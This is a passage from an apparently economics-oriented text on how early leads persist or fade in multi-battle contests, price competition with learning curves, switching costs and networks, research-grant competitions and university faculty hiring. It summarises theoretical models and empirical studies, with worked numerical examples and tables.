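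In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu, Li and Wu trace this to a property they call exchangeability. A contest is exchangeable if only the number of wins matters, not their order. A 2–1 score in a best-of-seven leaves the players in the same position whether the leader lost the first battle or the third. Ordinary races and tugs-of-war have this property, and so does Pólya's urn, where early luck also has a lasting effect.

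In an exchangeable contest, the order of wins and losses doesn't matter, so having won the first battle instead of losing it is worth exactly as much to a player as winning the next one, however many battles lie between them. An early win therefore continues to discourage the player who is behind, which makes it easier for the leader to win again and extend the lead. Deng and colleagues prove that total effort in such contests stays below the value of the prize by at least a fixed fraction, even as the number of battles grows without limit.

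Suppose instead that a player has to win several battles in a row, so a single loss wipes out any lead. The table compares the two rules for winning the contest when the players are equal, the prize is 1 and each battle uses the Tullock rule.

| Wins needed | Total effort, any order | First winner's chance, any order | Total effort, in a row | First winner's chance, in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
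| 2 | 0.64 | 88% | 0.68 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 90% | 0.78 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 91% | 0.84 | 63% |

When a player needs two wins, a best-of-three contest differs from one requiring consecutive wins only after each player has won once. The players are then level in the best-of-three, but if the wins must be consecutive, the player who has just won is ahead. The consecutive rule nearly doubles the stake that the loser of the first battle has in the second, from 0.25 to 0.47, because winning it brings a lead instead of a level score. As the required run of wins gets longer, total effort approaches the full value of the prize, and the first battle's winner has a chance of winning the contest that approaches one half.

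Random resets work in a similar way. In this version of a tug-of-war, the score has a fixed chance of returning to a tie after each battle. However small that chance is, total effort comes close to the value of the prize if the lead needed to win is large enough, because a reset will probably erase any lead before it becomes decisive.

More generally, Deng and colleagues prove that total effort comes close to the value of the prize only if each player is very likely, at some point, to be so far behind that it expects a payoff close to zero. The lead must therefore almost certainly change. They compare this to markets where a new technology reopens competition, as digital photography did in Kodak's market and smartphones did in Nokia's. These cases illustrate the idea but don't test it, and real firms earn profits throughout, not just one prize at the end.

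A sports organizer who wants suspense would prefer short memories, but players, who want to avoid effort, do better with long ones. When four wins are needed, the performance ratio is 0.37 if the wins can come in any order but only 0.16 if they must be consecutive.

### Tennis matches and laboratory contests

Tennis provides a natural test, because many professional matches go to the first player to win two sets. *Testing Contest Theory* (Malueg and Yates, 2010) used betting odds to find matches between equally skilled players. If equal players tried equally hard throughout, half of these matches would end in two sets. The theory predicts that more than half will, because in the second set the loser of the first tries less hard than the winner. It also predicts that both players are equally likely to win a third set. The results supported both predictions.

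But Malueg and Yates could observe only who won, not how hard the players tried. Differences in skill not reflected in the odds would also produce more two-set matches, though small differences would have little effect. If one player had a 60% chance of winning every set, 52% of matches would end in two sets, compared with 50% for evenly matched players.

Researchers can measure effort directly in a laboratory. Mago and colleagues measured it as the number of points a player chose to spend. They had 108 students each play 20 best-of-three contests, with a prize of 100 points per contest and a new randomly chosen opponent each time.

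Mago and colleagues designed their experiment to separate two explanations for a winning streak. In the theory, the leader spends more because it has more at stake, while in folk psychology winning itself builds confidence. In one version, luck played a larger role and each battle carried a prize of 25 points, chosen so that leader and laggard had equal stakes when the score was 1–0. Any advantage for the winner of the first battle would then have to be psychological.

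They found no such advantage. Winners of the first battle spent 24.4 points on the second, losers spent 23.3, and 51% of contests ended after two battles, almost exactly as predicted. In the two versions where the leader had more at stake, leaders did spend more than laggards. But spending points is less tiring and less exciting than playing tennis, so confidence might still matter where effort means physical or mental work.

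The laggards were much less discouraged than the theory predicts. In the second battle, they were predicted to spend one third as much as the leaders in the version without battle prizes, and 60% as much in the version with battle prizes and the plain Tullock rule. They actually spent at least three quarters as much in both versions. Without battle prizes, 61% of contests ended after two battles, compared with a predicted 75%.

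Both players also spent far more than the theory predicts. Without battle prizes, each spent an average of about 61 points per contest instead of the predicted 32, so together they spent about 122 points on a prize of 100. Mago and colleagues consider explanations including mistakes, a wish to beat the opponent, enjoyment of winning, and reluctance to give up after spending so much already.

When the higher effort always wins, the theory's prediction is more extreme and the evidence fits it less well. In *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, Zou and Cai recruited 120 people to compete in groups of three or six for a prize of 1,000 tokens, which went to the first to win two battles. In theory, everyone except the winner of the first battle should then give up, so every contest should end after two battles. In groups of three, the others still spent an average of 254 tokens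 each on the second battle, and only 46% of contests ended there.

Zou and Cai also describe an earlier experiment by Zizzo that imitated a patent race, in which a player needed ten wins and the Tullock rule decided each battle. Leaders didn't spend significantly more than followers, and followers didn't necessarily drop out as the gap widened. The result is harder to interpret because participants had limited budgets, so they also had to decide how to spread their money over the race.

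Results from tug-of-war contests are similar. In Konrad and Kovenock's model, equally strong players put all their effort into the first battle. *The Tug-of-War in the Laboratory*, by Deck and Sheremeta, reports an experiment based on that model. Participants often spent less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones. Spending also tended to rise the longer the contest lasted.

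People therefore respond to stakes in roughly the direction the theory predicts, especially when luck plays a part. But almost no laboratory evidence supports the prediction that a player who falls behind will give up completely after one loss.

### Can it help to be slightly behind?

Some researchers have argued that a small deficit is an advantage because it motivates players. In 2011, Berger and Pope reported that being slightly behind at half-time made professional and college basketball teams more likely to win, which is the opposite of the discouragement effect.

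In *Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (2022), Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder extended the analysis to large samples of matches in Australian football, American football and rugby. They found no evidence in any of the three that being slightly behind helps a team win. In basketball, they found the effect in matches from the men's professional league, the NBA, during the years that Berger and Pope had studied, but not in NBA matches from other years, college matches or the women's professional league. When they combined the results across sports and competitions, they could not reject the possibility that being slightly behind has no effect.

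If trailing slightly at half-time helps teams in one league during one period, but not in the same league at other times, the benefit was probably due to chance. The lack of a benefit doesn't show that trailing players lose heart, though. A basketball team one point down at half-time can draw level with a single basket, while a tennis player who has lost the first set of three has to win both of the others.

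## Firms whose past sales help them sell again

A firm that has outsold its rival often wins the next sale more easily. It may have learned to make its product more cheaply, its customers may find switching inconvenient, or buyers may want whatever most other people use. Its past sales are then a record, like a department's tally of star hires. But a firm also sets a price for every sale, so it can choose how much profit to give up now to improve its record.

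### Two firms bidding for one buyer at a time

Learning by doing is the fall in a firm's costs as it gains experience. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms that sell similar products to a series of buyers. Each sale lowers the seller's future costs until the seller reaches the bottom of its learning curve. The firms don't know each buyer's tastes, so a lower price improves a firm's chance of a sale without guaranteeing it.

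Let c be a firm's cost today, and let W and L be its continuation values after winning and losing the next sale. Winning the sale at price p brings p − c now and a future worth δW instead of δL. The firm therefore sets its price as if its cost were

c − δ(W − L)

The firm with the lower adjusted cost charges less and is more likely to make the sale. If both have the same cost today, that firm is the leader when

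W(leader) − L(leader) > W(laggard) − L(laggard)

or, after moving two terms across,

W(leader) + L(laggard) > W(laggard) + L(leader)

The left-hand side is the two firms' joint future profit if the leader wins the sale, and the right-hand side is their joint future profit if the laggard wins it. With equal costs today, the leader has the better chance of winning when the left-hand side is larger. This is the joint-profit condition. It applies even though neither firm cares about the other's profit, because the difference between their stakes always equals the difference in joint future profit between the two outcomes.

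Suppose two firms compete for three buyers, one after another, and each buyer chooses the cheaper product. Each firm's first two units cost 10 each and every later unit costs 6, and the firms don't discount the future. One firm, the leader, has sold to the first buyer, but its next unit still costs 10, the same as the laggard's. If the leader wins the second buyer, it can make the last unit for 6 and sell it for just under 10, earning about 4. If the laggard wins, the firms will have equal costs again and compete the last price down to 10, so neither will earn anything on that sale. The leader would therefore charge as little as 6 to win the second buyer, while the laggard won't go below 10, so the leader makes the sale at just under 10.

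Winning the first sale adds 4 to a firm's later profit, so both firms offer the first buyer a price of 6. The winner loses 4 on that sale and earns it back on the third. The buyers receive the whole benefit of learning, paying about 26 in total instead of the 30 they would have paid if costs had stayed at 10.

Cabral and Riordan define "increasing dominance" to mean that the leader is more likely than the laggard to win the next sale. Under a stronger version, "increasing increasing dominance", the leader's chance also rises with the length of its lead. They prove that the stronger version holds if the discount factor is low enough or high enough. When it is low, the leader's lower cost today is decisive. They also prove that whenever the stronger version holds, learning makes the firms worse off, although society as a whole gains.

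But they constructed examples, with learning curves only two sales long, in which neither kind of dominance holds. Joint profit doesn't have to rise with the gap. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, point out that making a sale can even leave a firm worse off if its new position sets off a price war.

### When the gap widens and when it closes

In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked the same question about firms that compete through effort, such as research, instead of price. They found that competition tends to move in the direction that raises the firms' joint payoff.

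Suppose the leader earns 8 and the laggard 1 when the gap between them is wide, and each earns 3 when they are level. The leader then gains 5 by keeping its lead, while the laggard gains only 2 by catching up, so the leader works harder. If level firms earned 5 each, the leader would gain 3 and the laggard 4, and the gap would tend to close.

Budd and colleagues call this the joint-profit effect. Effort matters too, because the payoff is profit minus effort. In the best-of-three contest without battle prizes, the players' joint payoff is 1 if the leader wins the second battle but only 0.5 if the laggard does, because they then have to fight a third. The leader's stake in the second battle exceeds the laggard's by the same 0.5. The discouragement effect in that contest is therefore another case of the joint-payoff rule, and it arises entirely because a win by the leader spares both players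 further effort.

In numerical simulations, Budd and colleagues found that the pattern of effort and the direction in which the gap moves can reinforce each other. In some equilibria, this makes the laggard work harder even though every other effect favours the leader.

A lead can also grow when joint profit is the same at every score. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, each firm has a fixed research budget and chooses between two methods. Firms that choose the same method succeed or fail together, so the gap between them stays the same. If they choose different methods, their results are independent.

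A firm far ahead has more to lose from a narrower gap than to gain from a wider one, so it wants to copy its rival. Cabral compares it to the leading yacht in a two-boat race, which can protect its lead by "covering" the other boat. The laggard wants to do something different. Suppose the leader uses a method that succeeds with probability 0.50 and the laggard uses the other available method, which succeeds with probability 0.45. The gap then widens with probability 0.275 and narrows with probability 0.225. In equilibrium both firms choose at random, but the laggard leans towards the less promising method, so on average it falls further behind. If one method were much better, both firms would use it.

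### How an aircraft maker learns and forgets

Some of the first measurements of learning came from aircraft production. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output doubled. At that rate, the hundredth aircraft takes about 23% as much labour as the first.

Firms also lose production experience over time. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar and estimated that the company lost about 39% of its accumulated experience each year, or roughly 4% a month. Besanko and colleagues list the usual reasons: workers leave, production stops for a while, or nobody turns what individual workers know into company routine.

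Because experience fades, a factory's lead depends mostly on its recent output. If a factory loses 4% of its experience each month, its experience settles at 25 times its monthly output. A factory that builds four aircraft a month therefore ends up with the experience of 100 aircraft, and one that builds one a month ends up with 25. On Wright's curve, the larger factory then needs 36% less labour per aircraft. But if its output fell to one a month, it would lose half of its extra experience in about 17 months, however many aircraft it had built before.

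A leader that loses orders can therefore also lose its cost advantage. This makes each sale matter more, and Besanko and colleagues report that forgetting makes firms more inclined to cut prices. They left forgetting out of their own study of predation to avoid making aggressive pricing more likely there.

### Customers who find it costly to leave

Loyal customers affect a leader's prices differently. Someone who has learned to use one company's software may stay with it even if a rival charges less. The money or trouble it takes to change suppliers is called a switching cost.

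Suppose firm A has 60 captive customers, firm B has 30, and 100 new customers arrive. The new customers split equally if the firms' prices are equal, and five of them move to the cheaper firm for each difference of 1 in price. Captive customers will pay up to 25. Neither firm has production costs, and each must charge all its customers the same price.

If A cuts its price by 1, it attracts five new customers but loses 60 in revenue from its captive ones. This is like an extra cost of 12 per new customer, compared with 6 for B. If both firms consider only this year's profit, A charges 20 and B charges 18, so B wins 60 of the new customers and A wins 40. A's lead shrinks from 30 customers (60 to 30) to 10 (100 to 90), although A still earns more, 2,000 against 1,620. Without captive customers, both firms would charge 10.

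Firms that look ahead also have a reason to cut prices now, because today's new customers will be captive tomorrow. In *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, Beggs and Klemperer (1992) modeled both motives in a market that never ends, where new customers arrive and some old ones leave in every period. They found that prices and profits are still higher than they would be without switching costs. The market is also more attractive to a new firm, even though the established firm already has many customers, because those captive customers give the established firm less reason to compete for new ones.

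In Fabra and Garcia's *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, the dominant firm likewise charges more than its smaller rival and gives up market share. Higher switching costs slow the move towards equal shares. They also raise current prices if the firms are very unequal, because the leader has more to gain from its captive customers.

The lead can alternate between firms instead of shrinking smoothly. This may happen in *Multi-period Competition with Switching Costs* (1996), where customers stay in the market for a limited time. A firm with many captive customers charges a high price and loses most new customers, so in the next period it has few captive customers and charges a low price. In *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988), new firms keep entering to serve new customers, even when a single large firm could serve everyone more efficiently.

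### Networks and compatible products

A messaging service is more useful when more people are on it, which economists call a network effect. This helps the leading firm because its larger network is more attractive to the next buyer, who then makes it larger still.

The leader may use its advantage to charge more or to grow faster. In *Dynamic Price Competition with Network Effects*, Cabral found that very small and very large networks tend to charge more than medium-sized ones. The gap between two networks tends to widen when they are nearly equal in size. It tends to narrow when one is much larger, because the larger network sets a high price and lets some buyers go. A small early lead can therefore grow without producing a monopoly.

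Firms can also make their products work together. Suppose A has 60 users, B has 50, and buyers care about how many people they can reach. If the products are compatible, a buyer of either one can reach 110. A loses its lead of 10, but its buyers can reach 50 more people, which may attract buyers who would otherwise buy neither product. If A had 100 users and B had 10, compatibility would let A's buyers reach only 10 more people, and A would lose a lead of 90.

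In *Avoiding market dominance*, Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) model firms that choose their prices and whether to make their products compatible. Firms with similar numbers of users choose compatibility. Luck may then put one of them ahead, and if the gap becomes large enough, the leader may prefer to make its product incompatible. But in the model, the firms' pricing tends to keep the gap from growing that far. A laggard close to that point has a strong reason to cut its price, because losing one more sale could also mean losing access to the leader's users.

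A lead in users therefore doesn't have to lock in the way an early lead does in Pólya's urn, which has no prices. Firms set prices, so the laggard can make a better offer when its position becomes dangerous, and the leader can decide that another user isn't worth the discount.

### When the laggard leaves the market

A laggard can accept a small market share and hope to catch up, or it can close and sell its equipment for a scrap value X. It should leave when X is more than the discounted value of staying, which includes the chance that its rival leaves first. A small share isn't enough to make it leave if it has a good chance of catching up.

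Besanko and colleagues added this choice to a learning-curve model in which firms can also enter. In their main example, the first unit costs 10 to make, and each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 25% until it reaches about 3.25. One buyer arrives per period and chooses either firm or an outside product priced at 10. Each firm's scrap value varies randomly between 0 and 3, and only that firm knows it.

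They found three equilibria with exactly the same costs and demand. The table compares the most aggressive with the most accommodating.

| | Aggressive | Accommodating |
|---|---|---|
| Price offered to the first buyer | −34.78 | 5.05 |
| Leader's next price | 0.08 | 5.34 |
| Laggard's next price | 3.63 | 6.29 |
| Laggard's chance of the next sale | 3% | 28% |
| Laggard's chance of leaving, per period | 22% | 0% |
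| Most likely price in the long run | 8.54 | 5.24 |

In the aggressive equilibrium, both firms offer to pay the first buyer almost 35 to take the product. The winner then charges almost nothing while the laggard stays in the market without a sale. The laggard leaves whenever its scrap value is higher than the value of staying, which its 22% chance of leaving implies is about 2.0. By these figures, it has about a 91% chance of leaving before it makes a sale. Once the laggard leaves, the leader raises its price to more than 8, and no new firm enters.

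In the accommodating equilibrium, staying is always worth at least as much as the highest possible scrap value. The laggard accepts a 28% chance of the next sale and usually catches up. Both firms eventually reach the bottom of the learning curve and charge the same price.

The joint-profit condition helps explain the price war. In this example, a mature monopolist earns about 4.3 per period, while two mature rivals together earn about 2.0. The leader therefore gains more by driving the laggard out than the laggard gains by surviving. Whether the leader tries depends on what the firms expect. If both expect a price war to succeed, the first sale is very valuable and staying behind is worth little, so they set the low prices that make it succeed. If they expect to share the market, neither has enough reason to start a price war.

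The price war works here because the leader actually becomes more efficient as it sells and the laggard doesn't, whereas the chain store needed its competitors to be unsure whether it was tough. Besanko and colleagues found aggressive equilibria across a wide range of costs and demand, most often when learning was fast, the products were close substitutes and scrap values were high. Such equilibria might be rarer with more than two firms, since one firm would pay for the price war and all the survivors would benefit.

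### Which low prices are predatory?

A low price can help a firm learn, stop its rival from learning, drive its rival out, or do all three. In the 1960s and 1970s, American television makers accused Japanese producers of predatory pricing, but the Japanese firms may have been cutting prices to gain experience.

Besanko and colleagues separate the motives by allowing for the possibility that neither firm makes the sale. Let U be the value of a firm's future, and let r be the chance that its rival makes the sale if it doesn't. The firm sets its price as if its cost were

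c − [U(it sells) − U(neither sells)] − r[U(neither sells) − U(rival sells)]

The first bracket is the advantage-building motive, which is what the firm gains from its own progress. The second is the advantage-denying motive, which is what it gains by preventing its rival's progress. If every buyer buys from one of the two firms, r is 1 and the brackets combine into the single stake in Cabral and Riordan's model.

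Suppose a leader's cost is 10 and r is 1. Its future is worth 54 if it makes the sale, 50 if neither firm does and 47 if the rival does. It then prices as if its cost were 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, where the 4 comes from making the sale itself and the 3 from holding the rival back. Suppose also that the firm's future values stay the same when a regulator steps in. If the regulator objected to the entire reduction of 7, the firm would price as if its cost were 10. If it objected only to the 3, the firm would price as if its cost were 10 − 4 = 6. The regulator could also object only to the part of the reduction that comes from making the rival more likely to leave, which could include some of the 4 and some of the 3. If that part were 2, the firm would price as if its cost were 10 − 5 = 5.

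The broadest rule treats any sacrifice of current profit as predatory and is closely related to the Areeda–Turner test. The narrowest rule is close to a definition in Cabral and Riordan (1997), *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare*. They call an action predatory if another action would have made the rival more likely to survive and would have been more profitable if the rival's chance of survival had stayed the same.

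Besanko and colleagues then computed what would happen if an all-knowing regulator could make firms ignore each kind of incentive. The table's figures are averages over a range of learning rates and degrees of product similarity. The second column covers only cases with several equilibria.

| Incentives that firms must ignore | Equilibria eliminated | Consumers' long-run gain per period | Consumers' total discounted gain |
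|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.57 | 123.6 |
| All effects on the future | 98% | 5.41 | 70.0 |
| Holding back the rival's progress | 96% | 5.46 | 121.3 |
| Making the rival more likely to leave | 49% | 4.88 | 122.1 |

The broadest rule helps later customers, but it cuts consumers' total gain by 43% because firms compete less hard for early sales. The middle rule helps later customers slightly more and harms early ones much less. It would be hard to enforce because a regulator can observe a firm's price but not how much the firm thinks a rival's next sale would cost it. The effects also depend on the industry. The narrowest rule tended to improve results in the main example, where each doubling of experience cuts costs by 25%, but tended to worsen them when each doubling cuts costs by 30%.

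Consumers may lose from predation even if they never see a low price. In Cabral and Riordan's 1997 model, firms choose how much to produce, and one of them can avoid a fixed cost next year by leaving the market. Suppose buyers would buy 12 units at a price equal to the firms' starting cost per unit, and one fewer for each increase of 1 in the price. Each unit a firm makes this year lowers its cost per unit next year by 0.5.

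If each firm makes 4 units this year, the second firm stays next year as long as its fixed cost is below about 21.8. Now suppose the first firm expands to 6 units and the second cuts back to 2. Total output is still 8, so this year's price doesn't change. But the second firm has learned less and its rival has learned more, so the second firm now stays only if its fixed cost is below about 13.4. If its fixed cost is 18, the first firm's expansion drives it out, and next year's total sales are 7.5 units instead of 9.3.

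If the fixed cost had been 25, the second firm would have left anyway. The expansion would then have helped consumers, because a more experienced monopolist has lower costs and would sell 7.5 units instead of 7. Cabral and Riordan conclude that a ban on predation may help or harm consumers, and that a price below cost is neither necessary for predation nor proof of it. But they think some restrictions are practical. After the British chemical company ECS complained, its Dutch rival AKZO agreed with the European Commission not to cut its normal prices in the market it was allegedly trying to force ECS out of.

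## Research grants and university hiring: what the records show

In Kleinberg and Oren's hiring model, a department that hires a star early is more likely to hire the next one, and a department that falls far enough behind stops competing. Testing this directly would require a list of every offer that departments made, including the ones candidates refused. Research grants leave a more complete record, because a funder knows who applied, how reviewers scored each proposal, who won and who applied again. Later reviewers can also often see a researcher's past grants, much as job candidates can see a department's past hires.

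### Either side of a funding line

Researchers who have won grants tend to win more. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a "Matthew effect", in which recognition goes disproportionately to scientists who already have it. But repeated success doesn't show that winning one grant helps a researcher win the next, because the best researchers would keep winning even if reviewers ignored past results.

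Researchers separate the two explanations by comparing applicants who barely won with applicants who barely lost. Suppose a funder can pay for 20 proposals, and reviewers give the 20th a score of 81.2 and the 21st a score of 81.0. Different reviewers could easily have reversed their order. Over many competitions, applicants just above the line should therefore be about as able as those just below it. If their careers later diverge, the grant is the likely cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, measures the effect of winning only for applicants near the line. The effect may be different for those ranked much higher or lower.

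### Narrow winners in the Netherlands

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent doctoral graduates. The funder used a strict cutoff, so every winner had a higher score than every loser. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers and looked at who applied for the next grant in the same scheme, a midcareer award of up to €800,000.

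| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the midcareer grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won it | 26% | 10% |
| Success rate among those who applied | 44% | 25% |
| Full professor 10–16 years later | 28% | 19% |

The third row follows from the first two. Applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the ranking didn't differ significantly in their later success, so the jump occurs only at the funding line.

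The average funding gap between narrow winners and narrow losers grew from €40,000 after four years to about €180,000 after eight, not counting the first grant. By then, the winners had received more than twice as much later funding as the losers.

Bol and colleagues attribute "a substantial portion" of the difference in midcareer success to losers applying less often. The table allows a rough estimate of that portion. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, 15% of them would have won, which closes 30% of the gap. If the winners had applied as rarely as the losers, 18% of them would have won, which closes 52%. So about two fifths of the gap comes from the decision to apply. Both calculations assume that the people who did not apply would have done as well as those who did. If they were weaker, the share is smaller.

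The losers who didn't apply may have made the same kind of calculation as a trailing department. Someone who thinks an application is worth the effort only if the chance of winning is better than one in three would apply at 44% but not at 25%. These losers hadn't simply left academia or moved abroad.

Unsuccessful applicants may also have concluded too much from one result. Suppose applicants believe that half of people like them have a 40% chance in any competition and the other half have a 10% chance, but don't know which half they are in. By Bayes' rule, a winner should expect a 34% chance next time and a loser 22%. But applicants just above and just below the funding line are practically the same. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that good candidates don't misjudge their odds and give up.

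Winners succeeded more often when they did apply, but their publications and citations didn't jump at the funding line, so the first grant hadn't made their research measurably better. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier award itself, which would make this a case of reputation as a record. The money may also have given winners more time to write a good proposal, and the data can't separate these explanations.

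The early winners pulled ahead, and many losers stopped competing. But 40% of the narrow losers still applied, whereas in the hiring model all laggards with the same record and the same number of rounds left make the same choice. Real applicants have different alternatives, so some may reasonably give up while others continue.

### American near-losers who stayed

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found a more complicated pattern at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They studied junior scientists who applied for an R01 grant between 1990 and 2005, including 561 who narrowly won and 623 who narrowly lost. The grant was worth an average of $1.3 million over five years.

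Some proposals below the NIH line get money and some above it don't, so the analysis has to allow for this. If 90% of applicants just above a line and 10% of those just below it received grants, an eight-point difference in a later outcome would imply that a grant changes that outcome by 8/0.8 = 10 points.

By this method, a narrow loss raised a scientist's chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. Leaving is another example of concession, although people who stop applying to the NIH may continue their research elsewhere.

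Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by the losers who remained were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The losers received $0.29 million less per person from the NIH in those five years, but the difference disappeared in the following five.

The Dutch funding gap kept growing, but it was measured across everyone who had applied for the first grant, including those who never applied again. The American comparison includes only people who stayed in the system. A gap can close among people who keep competing and still widen across the whole group.

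Leaving out the people who quit also biases the citation result. If the weaker losers leave, the average of those who remain rises even though nobody has improved. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing winners until both groups had lost the same proportion of members. They removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers and the most publications overall, which gave the remaining winners the best possible average. The losers were still ahead, so they concluded that selection couldn't explain the whole difference and that the setback itself had probably made some people better.

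The correction fails, though, if losers apply again only after a recent success and winners apply again regardless. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 losers, and 50 people in each group go on to write an important paper. Sixty winners apply again whatever they have written, so 30 of them have an important paper. Fifty losers apply again, and all of them have one. Removing the ten weakest winners leaves 30 out of 50 with an important paper, compared with 50 out of 50 among the losers. The losers look far better, even though the two original groups were identical and nobody learned anything from being rejected.

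### Repeating both studies

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated both analyses in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, using 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers won a later grant. Among those near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the overall gap therefore comes from differences between the applicants. The effect of winning is much smaller than in the Dutch study, and it is uncertain because only about 1,700 people were near the line.

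To use the rest of the data, Traag and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates each applicant's quality from citations and review scores. In the model, an average applicant's chance of applying again within five years is 36% after a win and 29% after a loss. An earlier win did not reliably raise later review scores. On this evidence, an early win matters mainly because the winner is more likely to try again. This is more consistent with the prediction that losers stop competing than with the idea that a record improves the odds of each contest.

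The data follow applicants only within a single funder, so a loser who won a grant elsewhere looks like someone who gave up. The real effect may therefore be even smaller. Results also varied by funder. Among applicants near the funding cutoff at Luxembourg's national fund, 46% of winners and 14% of losers won a later grant. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, losers did better than winners (50% versus 38%), though the difference could be due to chance. The Canadian funder gives some highly ranked losers a smaller "bridge" grant, which may help them stay in the competition.

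The evidence that a setback helps was weaker. Among applicants near the funding cutoff who applied again five years later, the losers' papers had received 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for the winners' papers. But when Traag and colleagues counted everyone near the cutoff, including those who did not reapply, the two groups' later papers were cited about equally. If rejection had improved people's work, the rejected applicants as a whole should have shown some improvement, unless those who gave up got worse. One of the paper's reviewers added that a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, seemed to account for the result. Basketball's half-time effect similarly depended on one league in certain years.

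Selection is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for these six funders. The NIH wasn't among them, so the replication doesn't rule out that some American scientists learned from their rejection.

British evidence also suggests that early winners gain more in money than in research output. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 applicants who reached the final stage of a Medical Research Council competition. The winners later raised more research income, but overall they didn't publish more or receive more citations. Among women, however, winners were cited more than losers. The study weighted applicants, rather than using a funding line, so that winners and losers matched in age, past grants, publications and other recorded characteristics. This method can't correct for a strength that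 only the judges noticed. The study also left out losers who won a similar award from another funder, which may have made losing look more harmful than it was.

### Where American professors come from

Universities have no equivalent of a funding line, but there is extensive data on where professors trained and where they work. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 295,089 professors employed at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. Of the professors with American doctorates, 80% had trained at 20.4% of universities. Five universities (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford) had trained 13.8% of these professors.

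Wapman and colleagues also ranked universities by prestige, using only the hiring data. A university ranks high if other high-ranking universities hire its graduates. Depending on the field, only 5% to 23% of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. Some hierarchy would appear even by chance, because a few universities produce so many graduates. So they shuffled the hires at random, keeping the number of graduates each university placed and the number of professors it hired the same. In 94 of 107 fields, the real hierarchy was steeper than the shuffled ones.

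The concentration barely changed during the decade. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every university trains the same number of professors and 1 at maximum inequality, stayed close to 0.75. This doesn't prove that the same universities remained on top, since two universities could swap places without changing the coefficient. Wapman and colleagues rely on earlier research that found the ranking itself relatively stable.

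Professors who trained at universities that produce few academics also leave the profession at nearly twice the annual rate of other professors, so graduates of the universities that produce the most academics make up a larger share of established professors than of new ones.

The same universities also lead when professors change jobs later in their careers. In *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026), the ranking based on these moves correlated at 0.75 with the ranking based on first hires. Of the universities in the top tenth of the first ranking, 74% were also in the top tenth of the second.

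According to *Decoding University Hierarchy and Prestige in China through Domestic Ph.D. Hiring Network* (2024), only 9.3% of academics with Chinese doctorates found posts at a more prestigious university than the one where they earned their doctorate, and the ranking of universities has become more rigid since the 1990s. Pólya's urn would produce this growing rigidity, because shares move a lot at first and then settle, but so would a government that gave its leading universities more money every year.

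These studies fit the prediction that early leaders stay ahead, but they can't show that early luck put them there. Wealth, location or better research could also keep a university on top. The data also can't show whether weaker departments give way or compete and lose, because they record whom each department hired but not whom it approached.

### Strong departments as better judges

Departments with strong records may also keep hiring well because they are better at recognizing talent. *Recruiting Talent* (Board, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Sadzik, 2020) shows that this alone can make a lead last, even if candidates care only about pay, not prestige.

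In their model, every applicant is either talented or untalented, and employers can't tell which. Each employer announces a wage and tests its applicants. A talented applicant always passes, while an untalented one fails with probability p, which is higher at employers with better judges. If a share q of the applicants is talented, the chance that someone who passes is talented is

q / (1 − (1 − q)p)

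Everyone applies to the highest-paying employer first. It hires from the full pool, and the people it rejects apply to the next one. The pool gets worse at every step because each employer hires a disproportionate share of the talented applicants.

Suppose a strong department identifies 60% of untalented applicants and a weak one identifies 40%. Suppose also that 25% of applicants in the full pool are talented, compared with 5% in a pool from which others have already chosen.

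| Chance that a new hire is talented | Full pool | Picked-over pool | Gain from the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong department | 45% | 12% | 34 points |
| Weak department | 36% | 8% | 28 points |

The strong department gains more from the better pool of candidates, so it is willing to pay more to choose first. Its new hires then judge the next candidates, which sustains its advantage. Even departments that begin equal become unequal over time. Some pay high wages and lose money at first, then recover the losses once their better staff make them more productive and better at hiring.

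A weak department could catch up by paying more, but the cost would exceed the benefit, so it offers less and accepts a worse pool of candidates, which is a form of concession. It could win the candidate it wants by paying enough, but it is too likely to pick the wrong person. The laggard in the hiring model, by contrast, is discouraged by its poor chance of winning the candidate it wants.

The result depends on talent being scarce. Board and colleagues assume that even the best judge, choosing from the full pool, is more likely to hire an untalented person than a talented one. If talent were common, an employer with nearly perfect judgement could wait and find good people among those others had rejected. The pattern could also reverse if a few talented employees were enough to judge applicants well, because weak employers would then bid aggressively for those few.

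The two models also differ on what is lost when the leader goes first. In the hiring model, a laggard that gives way prevents a contest that would leave the weaker candidate without an offer. In the recruiting model, when there are more applicants than jobs, more talented people would find posts if the worst judges chose first. Leading departments that choose first leave little talent for everyone else, whereas a department that hired completely at random would leave the pool as good as before, and the good judges could then choose from it.

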